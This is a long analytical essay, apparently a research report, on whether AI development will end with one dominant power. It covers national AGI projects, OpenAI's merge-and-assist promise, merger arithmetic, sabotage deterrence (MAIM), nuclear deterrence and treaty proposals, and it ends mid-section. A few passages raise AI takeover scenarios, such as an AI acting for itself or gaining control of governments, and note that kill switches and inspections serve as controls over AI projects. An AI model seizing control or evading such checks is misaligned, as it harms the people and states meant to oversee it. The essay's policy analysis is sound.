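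Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would be a decisive military technology, and he doesn't think a government would or should leave it to start-ups. Private companies, he says, can't protect their secrets from a determined Chinese espionage effort without the state's help. He also wants a proper chain of command over such powerful systems, and enough of a lead over China that the project can slow down for safety during an intelligence explosion.

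Forethought's 2024 paper *Should there be just one Western AGI project?* considers the same idea and leans against it. A single project would end the race among Western developers, but it might intensify the race with China, for instance by convincing Beijing it needed its own crash programme. Pooling chips could lengthen the Western lead, but bureaucracy and the loss of competition could shorten it. The paper's main objection is that one project would concentrate power. Several developers can check one another and give customers a choice. With only one, whoever controls it, whether a president or a small group inside the project, faces far fewer obstacles to misusing it.

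Aschenbrenner would answer that the alternative is to trust private chief executives, who face fewer constitutional limits than a president. This is a reasonable point about any one company, but several competing companies that a government can regulate face constraints that a merged project wouldn't. His argument is stronger if one company is about to pull far ahead of the others, because the choice is then between a private monopoly and a public one. The security case for a national project is weaker, because the government could help several companies protect their model weights without merging them.

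The two sides disagree less about how a national project would affect polarity. Combining all the American developers would remove the leader's closest rivals and leave a Chinese developer as the project's nearest competitor. On public measures, the lead would grow from weeks to about three months, even with no improvement to the models. Pooled computing power might then extend it.

The events of June fit part of Aschenbrenner's forecast. National security officials took control of an important decision once a model had alarming military uses, but they controlled only releases and left the companies separate, privately owned and in competition. In the executive order, Trump credited American leadership in AI to the industry's talent and to his refusal to burden it with regulation, which suggests the government was not about to take it over. Aschenbrenner's deadline is still one to two years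 away.

A national project also takes much longer to set up than a shutdown. Officials needed less than five hours on June 12 to get two models offline, but they would need at least months to negotiate contracts, move researchers to secure sites and combine data centres owned by competing companies. In a two-month takeoff, a government might be able to stop the leader but not have time to build its own project. In a three-year takeoff, it could do either. Slower progress makes it easier both to prevent a private pole and to create a national one, so its effect on unipolarity depends on which the government wants. Aschenbrenner expects AI to compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less, and on that schedule Washington would have to begin merging the laboratories well before the takeoff started.

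## OpenAI's promise to assist a rival, and mergers of AI developers

Leading developers could also join forces without a government making them. OpenAI promised something close to this in its 2018 Charter, where it committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It said it worried that the last stage of development would become a race that left too little time for safety.

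If OpenAI kept this promise, the leading developer would lose one of its closest rivals and gain that rival's help, perhaps including its researchers and chips. That would make a single dominant developer more likely.

### When the promise would apply

OpenAI left the details to agreements with each project, but suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". It didn't specify who would decide whether a project had reached this point or whether its values were good enough. By default, OpenAI's own managers and directors would make these judgments, and so decide whether their company should stop competing.

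The trigger is a forecast, so OpenAI could start assisting long before a takeoff began. Even a one-week takeoff would leave enough time if people saw AGI coming two years ahead. If AGI came as a surprise, OpenAI would still be competing when the takeoff started. Nobody has a reliable way to tell when the chance passes 50%.

While at OpenAI, Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands that included keeping the "merge-and-assist clause", according to reporting quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI #16*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has said of AGI that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* used this remark to argue against the company's plans to restructure.

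### Whether it still stands

The Charter is still on OpenAI's website, but its force is unclear. Under the old structure, the operating agreement of OpenAI's commercial arm put the Charter's principles above any obligation to make a profit, according to *What OpenAI told California's attorney general*. OpenAI became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. Its nonprofit parent, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director, and the Foundation's safety committee can veto safety-related decisions (Fortune, 2026). The committee might be able to block a reckless training run, but a veto wouldn't let it order the company to help Anthropic.

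In April 2026 Altman published *Our principles*, which doesn't contain the promise. He wrote only that OpenAI expects to need periods of collaboration with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project. That is probably right in practice, although Altman didn't explicitly withdraw the promise. In a blog post that month he had compared AGI to a "ring of power" and argued that nobody should have the ring, which is hard to reconcile with helping one project finish first.

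OpenAI seems to have dropped another commitment tied to AGI at about the same time. Its agreement with Microsoft had included a provision ending Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI was achieved. Willison (2026) noted on April 27 that this provision appeared to be gone.

### Whether its conditions have been met

Anthropic is the obvious candidate for OpenAI's help. Former OpenAI employees founded it after disagreements about safety, and its best public model was ahead of OpenAI's in October. The two-year condition is arguably met, since Davidson sees strong evidence that AI will soon fully automate AI research.

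The requirement that the other project get there first is harder to apply. If Anthropic has a 55% chance of building AGI within two years and OpenAI is only weeks behind, OpenAI's chance is probably also above 50%. Each could then say that the other should assist it. The clause applies most clearly when one developer is already far ahead, which is probably when OpenAI's help would change the outcome least.

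Critics have argued mostly about whether OpenAI abandoned the promise, and much less about whether the conditions for keeping it have been met. Altman's remarks to his staff in October suggest that he wouldn't act on it now anyway.

### Altman's three endings

Altman made these remarks at an internal meeting. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* first reported them on October 19 and describes the three endgames as proposals the industry has discussed. *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”*, by the Chinese journalist 龙, summarizes The Information's report in detail.

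The first path is an international organisation, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that enforces safety standards. Altman favours this path, which would leave the developers separate. He called the second path the "Demis plan", after DeepMind's founder Demis Hassabis, who proposed an AI counterpart to CERN about ten years ago. Under this plan, the main AI companies would effectively merge, or pool what they produce, and supply new models to cooperating countries.

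The third endgame is the "Eliezer plan", named after the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In it, the first developer whose AI can improve itself uses the resulting wealth to deprive everyone else of computing power, or to "melt everyone else's GPUs". Altman told staff, "Obviously I think that one's terrible", according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026). He said he included it only for completeness. Some employees took the name as a dig at Anthropic, because Yudkowsky has ties to several of its leading figures.

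Another Chinese summary, 新智元's *奥特曼曝出SI三大终局！最强AI只剩一家，否则熔掉全世界GPU* (2026), opens with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google merging into one company. The accounts of what Altman said refer only to the major AI companies, and none suggests that he proposed a deal. But 新智元 is right that the second and third paths both leave only one organisation able to build the strongest AI.

Altman said that OpenAI must decide within a year which path to promote. He also acknowledged that the first two would take large-scale coordination and that OpenAI can't give up its competitive advantage in the meantime. But 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026) points out that if every company has to stay in the race now so that it can build superintelligence safely later, none of them will slow down first.

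### The record of mergers

No merger or acquisition in 2025 or 2026 appears to have combined two frontier developers. SpaceX bought Elon Musk's xAI, a frontier developer, in 2026, but SpaceX is a rocket company.

The closest attempt came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and asked Amodei to replace him and to consider merging Anthropic with OpenAI. Amodei declined both offers, and Altman returned within days. A merger would be much harder to arrange now. According to 新智元, in October Anthropic was aiming to go public at a valuation of $2 trillion, while OpenAI was raising about $30 billion at a valuation above $1.4 trillion.

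### The standards body and antitrust law

The companies have had more success with looser cooperation, though that has also been difficult. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the two companies negotiated a deal to test each other's models, which reached the contract stage before it collapsed. In September 2026 both were working with Google on a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies first wanted federal oversight, then modelled their own body on FINRA, the industry-run organisation that oversees American brokers.

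The Authority would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents and accredit auditors. The companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* reports that the White House had drafted an order for a joint public-private regulator, but the effort stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia objected. The three companies still disagreed about whether the Authority should test models itself. They didn't expect its first assessments to cover Meta or most developers of open models.

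This kind of body wouldn't create a single pole, because each company would keep its own models, chips and staff. It could still affect the number of contenders. Expensive audits might keep smaller companies out, while shared safety methods might help companies that are behind.

Antitrust law makes even this much cooperation risky. On September 12 Amodei published an essay that called for a slowdown and asked the government to mediate safety talks or grant a narrow waiver for them. Two days later Altman said that OpenAI wouldn't wait for an exemption. The next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the three companies had already been working together for several weeks. On September 18 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), alleging an illegal agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact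 is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements. They treat Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's decision not to wait as proof of intent.

Lehane doesn't think a waiver is necessary, noting that airlines may already share sensitive information for safety reasons (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*). A bill that Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced in July would exempt some safety cooperation. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, is "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption, because both could protect them from new competitors. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the smaller developer Cohere, calls the idea "a cartel by another name".

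Lehane's safety argument is much weaker for a merger. Companies can warn each other about dangerous behaviour without merging, and a merger would end competition between them. American law forbids mergers that may substantially lessen competition, and a merger of two of the three leading developers would be an obvious target for enforcement.

### How much lead a merger adds

Effective compute is a developer's computing power, adjusted for how efficiently its software uses it. As an illustration, suppose two developers with equal effective compute merge, giving the combined company twice what either had. The merger saves them six months if effective compute normally doubles every six months, but only one month if it doubles every month.

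More generally, the gain is the doubling time multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the merged company's compute divided by the larger partner's.

| Merger | Doubling every six months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|
| Two equal developers | 6 months | 1 month |
| One developer and another half its size | 3.5 months | 0.6 months |
| Three equal developers | 9.5 months | 1.6 months |

The partners may well be unequal. In April OpenAI told investors that it had a computing advantage over Anthropic, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026).

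Suppose that two equal American developers merge when they are three months ahead of their nearest Chinese rival and compute doubles every six months. The merger extends their lead to nine months. If everyone improves six times faster, the original lead shrinks to two weeks and the merger extends it to six. The merger triples the lead in both cases, but if power conversion takes four months however fast AI improves, the nine-month lead is long enough, while the six-week lead is too short even if the rival can't resist until its own takeoff ends.

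The calculation leaves out several things that could matter more than the chips:

- The merged company would have both partners' secret methods. In Kokotajlo's terms, two developers with 30 different secret ideas each would have 60 together.
- It could stop running the same experiments twice and use the spare chips for research. That might make its progress permanently faster, whereas the table counts only a single jump.
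- Some of the best researchers might leave. Anthropic exists because a group of OpenAI's employees did exactly that, and many of its staff might refuse to work for OpenAI.
- The partners would no longer push each other. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the generative AI boom might have come more slowly without their rivalry. A merged company that relaxed could lose some of its new lead over China.

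### Whether there would be time to negotiate

A conventional merger takes months. The companies must agree on a price and on who will be in charge, their shareholders must approve, and American regulators normally have at least 30 days to review a large deal and can extend that period. Even the standards body, which requires far less, was expected to launch at least three months after the September plans. Developers that began talking at the start of a two-month takeoff would almost certainly finish too late.

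Developers might not need a full merger, though. A developer that had fallen behind could stop training its own models and rent its data centres to the leader, which might take only days if both had prepared the contract in advance. The promise in OpenAI's Charter could work this way. A fast takeoff therefore rules out mergers that nobody has prepared for, but developers could still carry out agreements made in advance.

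Speed also affects whether the companies want to merge. Two developers that are level both have a reason to merge, because each might lose the race. Once one is clearly pulling ahead, it needs its rival much less and will offer worse terms, though it may still want its rival's chips. In a fast takeoff, one could pull ahead within weeks. A slow takeoff gives the companies more time to make a deal, but also gives regulators more time to block it.

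A merger of American developers would still leave Chinese developers in place. Moonshot, for example, would keep its researchers, chips and government support regardless of what OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to. The American and Chinese governments are unlikely to let their leading companies join a foreign competitor while both treat AI as a strategic technology. Even the "Demis plan" would supply models only to countries that cooperate, so a country that refused could keep building its own.

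## The proposal to deter AI dominance by sabotage

Even if every American developer merged into one, China could try to stop the combined company before it achieved dominance. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang expect rivals to do this and propose a system of deterrence based on it. They call the system Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.

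### How the threat is meant to cap a lead

The argument is that a country behind in AI would rather disable a rival's superintelligence project than wait for it to succeed. If the rival keeps control of the superintelligence, it may be able to dictate terms to everyone else, and if it loses control, the AI may endanger everyone. Either result threatens the survival of the country that is behind. The leader knows this, so it has little reason to make a bid for dominance that somebody will probably sabotage.

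Rivals would mainly watch for an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does AI research without human involvement, and would leave ordinary AI services alone. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this made research only ten times faster overall, a decade of progress would take a year.

The possible responses escalate from espionage to secret interference with a model's training, then to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply. Physical strikes come next, though Hendrycks and colleagues doubt they would be needed, and the last step is to threaten things unrelated to AI. The state leading in AI could try to protect its data centres by building them underground. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and bring the total cost to several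 hundred billion dollars, and rivals could interfere before the site was finished.

They hope for a stalemate that delays superintelligence until states can agree on limits and inspect one another. In the meantime, each state would explain what it would respond to and how. It would also build its data centres far from cities and leave them unfortified, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences.

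The threat of sabotage limits a lead only if more than one side can carry it out. Suppose the leader is three months ahead and an attack sets it back by six. The attacker is now three months ahead, and the former leader has the same reason to attack. If both can keep attacking, neither gets far ahead for long, but if only one can, sabotage just changes who wins. China would also have to disable several American companies at about the same time, because the best of them are only weeks apart.

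### Whether rivals would recognise the moment

AI improves in small steps, whereas a missile launch is unmistakable. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney ask which step China would treat as intolerable. Whoever is ahead could advance gradually without ever doing anything that seemed to justify an attack. Wildeford and Delaney add that rivals may be unable to see the work or to judge how dangerous it is.

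Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a recursion is a usable red line and that deterrence can work without a precise one. American generals, for example, have indicated that they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They haven't specified how destructive it would have to be, but rivals seem reluctant to test the threshold.

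The example shows that a vague threat can protect something, such as a power grid, when everyone can see that it is under attack. A recursion is harder to detect. Anthropic estimates that the share of its research led by Claude rose from almost nothing to about a quarter in six months, and foreign officials would have to set a threshold for sabotage somewhere on such a curve without seeing it. If they waited for full automation, most of the acceleration might already have happened, but a threshold of 30% or 50% could mean attacking a company for using its own product in its research.

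Officials might also see the evidence and not believe it. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that China would follow American projects closely and that American security is probably too weak to prevent this. It also notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that language models will lead to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers in general are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction.

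In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND doubts that there will be a decisive moment to recognise. He expects many small steps and very uneven progress across fields. Because new discoveries will need testing and new products will need factories, he thinks no single advance will let one country impose its will. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, and stay roughly level. Each would also spread out and protect its data centres so that an attack would achieve little.

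If Mazarr is right that progress will be gradual, sabotage is mostly unnecessary because nobody will get far enough ahead to need stopping. If he is wrong, his precautions would make a runaway leader harder to stop. He acknowledges that crossing a single profound threshold could change the situation.

### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

Sabotaging a nuclear power risks nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Mazarr thinks the threat of sabotage is not credible, because neither country could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

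Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics judge the proposal by the standards of retaliation when its purpose is prevention. A saboteur doesn't need to survive an attack and strike back, and sabotage can work even if nobody finds out who did it. They compare the proposal to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. But Iran, unlike the United States and China, had no nuclear weapons to respond with.

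A more recent example came in March 2026, when Iranian drones or missiles hit three Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain and forced them offline (Kahn 2026, *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). These were probably the first deliberate air strikes on data centres in any conflict. They confirm that data centres are vulnerable, but they are weak evidence about whether China would strike data centres in Virginia in peacetime, because Iran was already at war and wasn't trying to stop an AI project.

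Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) also object, in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, that a country loses about as much by giving up its project as by having a rival destroy it, so it may as well continue and hope the project survives. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is still useful, because a leader that continues must spend heavily on protection and has less left for research. The effect on polarity depends on whether the leader's lead shrinks, and much less on whether the threat deters the leader or an attack stops it.

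Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a war over something as apparently harmless as training an AI, but they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They think an attack would be most likely if a rival were visibly going through an intelligence explosion.

### How takeoff speed changes the window

A saboteur has to notice what is happening, agree on a response and act before the leader can protect itself. The American government faced an easier version of this problem with Anthropic. It already knew about Mythos and had legal power over the developer, but it still took about two months to impose controls. A foreign government would have to rely on spies.

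Suppose a rival needs eight weeks to respond after the first sign of a recursion, and can no longer stop the leader once the recursion ends.

| Length of recursion | Visible from the start | Hidden for the first half |
|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 5 weeks too late | 6.5 weeks too late |
| 12 weeks | 4 weeks to spare | 2 weeks too late |
| 52 weeks | 44 weeks to spare | 18 weeks to spare |

Secrecy changes the result only in the middle row. It is also easier to keep when progress comes from software. A satellite can photograph a new data centre, but the building may look much the same whether its chips are used to serve customers or to design the next model.

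The two sides disagree about which row is realistic. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that a recursion could take days to weeks, too little time for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time to superintelligence at months to years, and that if it were shorter, inspections would let states set earlier red lines. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* identifies the underlying assumption that others can monitor progress and interrupt it before it produces AI smarter than humans.

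A state that had agreed on its red lines and planned its operations in advance might need one week to respond instead of eight, and could then act within a three-week recursion if it detected the start. But plans don't help a government that learns of the recursion only after it ends.

Even a successful attack may fail to prevent a single pole if the takeoff is fast. Suppose the recursion takes three months, and a rival one month behind disables the leader's data centres for six months. The rival then has time to complete its own recursion first and could become the single pole itself. In a takeoff lasting five years, the same attack would delay the leader by only a tenth of that time, and the two would remain close.

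How quickly leaders expect AI to advance also affects whether they attack. A RAND study quoted in the newsletter Import AI concluded that preventive attack is most likely if leaders believe AI will bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for the first country. A takeoff of several months may therefore carry the greatest risk of sabotage, because its speed would frighten rivals but still leave them time to act.

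In her chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Sarah Kreps instead worries most about a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI. She argues that a faster and more open race could be safer because it would leave less time for miscalculation. A faster race would also give rivals less time for an attack that didn't result from miscalculation.

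### When the leader attacks

The country that is ahead might also attack, not just the one that is behind. The RAND study that Import AI quotes began as a working paper by Burdette and Demelash, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which examines whether states would go to war to secure the benefits of AGI or deny them to others. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, concludes that war is unlikely, but that states would be more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

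This is a problem for the claim that sabotage keeps the world multipolar. A leader that disables its followers' data centres lengthens its lead, and could disable them again whenever they recovered. The leader might also be more confident than its followers, since it would know what its AI can do and they would have to guess.

American analysts are already considering attacks by the United States. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, urges the government to rehearse a scenario in which it must decide when and how to block a Chinese AGI project. It also recommends preparing to steal the technology if China gets it first. The United States leads in AI on public measures, so a successful intervention would probably favour American dominance, while theft would help to prevent Chinese dominance.

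### Nuclear weapons as a separate limit

If sabotage fails and one country ends up with much better AI than the rest, its rivals may still have nuclear weapons. In the same collection as Kreps, the political scientist James Fearon argues that those weapons would be enough to prevent conquest.

Nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. This is why even North Korea can resist the United States, as Winter-Levy also noted. Fearon compares older great-power wars to wrestling matches, which the stronger side tends to win. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A country fighting for its survival will often accept more risk than one that wants to dominate it.

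A leader could escape this limit by destroying all of a rival's weapons in a strike or by building a near-perfect defence. Fearon doubts that AI would make either possible. To disarm a rival, the leader would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at almost the same time. Such a strike would depend on thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse, so even a very capable AI would struggle to estimate the chance of success.

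Suppose the rival has 100 launchers and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To have a 99% chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need a 99.99% chance against each launcher.

The chances wouldn't really be independent, because one flaw in the attacker's plan could save many launchers, and one attack on the rival's command network could disable them all. Fearon expects states to isolate these networks more thoroughly as the danger grows. He adds that such an attack would have only a temporary effect, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

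Rivals can also add decoys, hide their forces better or find new ways to deliver warheads. Russia has already responded to American missile defences by developing a nuclear-powered torpedo called Poseidon. An attacker would have to overcome every such measure, including any it didn't know about.

#### Whether a superintelligence could find a way

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI might undermine nuclear deterrence by locating submarines in a "transparent" ocean, pinpointing mobile launchers or making missile defence work. They distinguish this "strategic monopoly" from "subnuclear dominance", in which a country could subdue its adversaries in many ways but still couldn't ignore their nuclear weapons. Under the definition used here, subnuclear dominance leaves the world multipolar if the nuclear rivals can refuse the leader's demands and survive.

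Rendall and colleagues go further. They say that people speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state are like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon grants that some imaginable abilities, such as highly effective mind control, would end deterrence. But he objects that nobody can plan sensibly for an AI that can do anything the laws of physics allow. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable.

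Fearon's argument is stronger as long as humans decide whether to attack. They would need to be nearly certain of success, and an AI's assurance that an untested plan will work may not be enough. His argument applies less to an AI acting for itself, which might not care whether its country's cities survive. It also doesn't cover a leader that gains control of other countries from within, and Fearon expects AI to make subversion campaigns more effective.

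Speed matters here too, because countermeasures take time. If an AI found a way to track submarines and its owner could exploit it within six months, a rival that needed five years to build a different kind of force would be vulnerable. But the attacker would also need sensors and weapons, so rapid software progress alone wouldn't create this gap. The leader's factories would also have to speed up while its rivals' factories didn't.

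Nuclear weapons also protect the country leading in AI. Fear of retaliation may stop China from bombing American data centres, just as it stops the United States from conquering China. And if Fearon is right, China has much less reason to attack, since American superintelligence wouldn't threaten its survival. Karl Mueller's chapter in the collection warns that governments act on what they believe. One that wrongly expected to lose its deterrent might still attack.

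### Why weaker powers may fail to unite

Countries that are behind could also band together to pool their chips and researchers, refuse to supply the leader, or share the risks of opposing it. In Davidson's calculation, the rest of the world starts with three times American output, so a united bloc would be formidable.

Such blocs are hard to form, partly because each member would prefer the others to contribute. Suppose that three rivals would each lose 30 units if the leader dominated them, and that stopping the leader would use up 45 units in total. Together they would lose 90, so they should act. But no country gains by acting alone, and if they agree to contribute 15 each, every member is tempted to contribute nothing and rely on the other two.

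The leader can make this worse by offering some countries access to its AI in exchange for staying out. Many countries also fear a neighbour more than a distant leader. India, for example, might see Chinese AI as a greater danger than American AI. In ancient China, the states threatened by Qin repeatedly formed alliances that fell apart, and Qin conquered the last six of them one after another between 230 and 221 BC.

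Coalitions have also succeeded, though European powers needed seven of them and more than twenty years to defeat revolutionary and Napoleonic France. A two-year takeoff would leave a coalition little time for failed attempts unless its members had agreed in advance on what to do. Sabotage is easier in this respect because one capable and determined state can attempt it without waiting for allies.

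### What would make these limits outweigh speed

For sabotage to matter more than takeoff speed, rivals would have to be able to stop a leader in both fast and slow takeoffs. They would need continuous, reliable information from inside the leading projects and plans they could carry out within days. Each attack would have to delay the leader by longer than its lead, and the rivals would have to be able to repeat it. At least two powers would need to have these abilities and be willing to risk a nuclear response. If any of this takes months to arrange after the takeoff begins, takeoff speed largely determines whether sabotage works.

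Nuclear deterrence could matter more than takeoff speed even if no state notices a rival's AI progress or does anything new in response. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance that AI will ever let its owner overcome a nuclear rival's deterrent, regardless of takeoff speed, then shortening the takeoff from ten years to ten days could raise the probability that a state achieves unipolarity through conquest or coercion by at most 10 percentage points. If the forecaster's estimate were 80%, speed could make a difference of up to 80 points.

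The forecaster's answer may depend on speed, because a slower takeoff gives nuclear states more time to fix any weakness that AI exposes. The ten-point limit also leaves out routes to unipolarity that don't require overcoming a deterrent, such as an agreement among the nuclear powers or an AI that gains control of their governments.

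## Proposals for a single international AI project

States could also try to create a single pole by signing a treaty to build the most advanced AI together and forbid anyone else from building it. The Baruch Plan proposed a similar arrangement for dangerous atomic work.

### The Multinational AGI Consortium

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a laboratory that would be the only one in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Powerful states such as the United States and China could found it with a few supporters, and any other country could join.

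Everyone else would have to stay below a limit on the computation used to train a model. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. Member countries would order cloud companies, which already track their customers' computation use, to block larger training runs, and would check that other members did the same. Because a developer could avoid the cloud companies by buying its own chips, members would also keep a directory of advanced chips. They would refuse to sell chips, chip designs or chip-making machines to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. Specialised systems, such as those that read medical scans, would remain legal.

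The consortium would keep its AI on computers with no internet connection, perhaps in a neutral country such as Singapore. It would first try to build provably safe models that were as capable as existing ones, and would make them more capable only if it succeeded. Members would share the scientific and economic benefits, but only a small, vetted group would work on the most advanced systems.

The proposal has no voting rule, although someone would have to decide when a model was safe enough to extend. *Taking control* (2023), which presents a later version of the plan, leaves that decision to world leaders and AI experts. The American and Chinese governments could easily disagree about it. Hausenloy and colleagues set political feasibility aside, but suggest that national bans in the United States and a few other countries could come first and a treaty later. No government appears to have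 taken up the plan.

At first, MAGIC wouldn't be a single pole under the definition used here, because several members would have armed forces able to destroy the laboratory. It could become one later. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) points out that whoever governs the first AGI project decides, by default, what its AI obeys. If that AI quickly became superintelligent, the project might gain a decisive advantage and become a de facto world government. This is more likely if the intelligence explosion is fast, lasts a long time and doesn't rely on outside suppliers. Takeoff speed therefore matters even after states sign a treaty, since it affects whether the project becomes more powerful than the states that founded it.

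### A project modelled on Intelsat

Forethought's design borrows from Intelsat, the organisation that the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run a worldwide satellite communications system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the United States began with 60.1% of the votes and could never fall below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision also required another 12.5% of the votes from partners. Private companies built the satellites under contract.

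Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) applies this model to AI. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and four countries that matter to the chip supply chain: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Others, including China, could buy a stake and join later. The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries in good standing, and the remaining 23% would be for sale to countries, companies and individuals. Only countries could vote, in proportion to their shares.

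Countries would need the project's permission to train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times MAGIC's limit. Members would also have to let inspectors verify that such a model wasn't gaining the ability to automate much of AI research. Non-members that complied would get a share of the profits, access to some models and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. Members would end all AI-related trade with countries that didn't comply.

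The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. By the formula used earlier for mergers, this would add about 9.5 or 20 months to its lead if effective compute doubled every six months. Half of the data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, which nobody could decrypt unless two thirds of the founders agreed.

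Under the earlier rule, a project that any founder could switch off isn't a single pole, no matter how much it dominates outsiders. A single pole would emerge if the switches stopped working. It would be the United States if it had seized the machines, or the project's board if nobody had.

Forethought published the design in January 2026 as unfinished work, in a line of research that its author didn't plan to pursue further.

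### Agreements that keep several developers

*AI 2040*, by Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project, proposes an agreement between the United States and China. Each country would regulate its own companies, and everyone could check what the others were doing. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported the plan's release in July.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the plan's text, describes the plan's steps. The two governments would jointly control where new chips go and use customer records to trace existing ones. They would then move the chips to data centres both sides could audit. Developers would publish their research methods, helping those behind to catch up. Both countries would raise a shared ceiling on AI capability at the same rate. They would pause in the mid-2030s, when AI matched the best human experts, and build superintelligence in about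 2040.

The plan also limits economic growth by confining AI-driven growth to jointly monitored zones. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%, the ratio between them would rise about ninefold in ten years. The limit is meant to prevent this gap, and would block the route to dominance that Davidson describes.

But the plan may not keep the world multipolar for good. Around 2040, governments would give the final say over nuclear weapons to AIs they were certain they could trust. If the AIs of different countries then enforced one settlement on everybody, the result would be close to Bostrom's singleton.

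Britain's Manchester Compact is far less ambitious. Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced on November 30, 2026 that he would seek it during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four "guardrails". People must be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong, developers must disclose risks and incidents, independent experts must be able to check the developers, and AI must be a force for good that bad actors can't get hold of. None of these limits the number of developers or how powerful their AI may become.

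The last guardrail might even help the leaders. According to the transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), the prime minister said that developers should concentrate models in the hands of good actors. That would slow diffusion, which AI 2040 deliberately speeds up.

Neither agreement existed in December 2026. Kokotajlo's team put the chance of something like AI 2040 happening at 5–20%, according to an interview with him (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). The Manchester Compact is still a goal without an agreed text. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The G20's previous statement on the subject, *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), opens with productivity, industry and economic growth.

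### Whether there is time to agree

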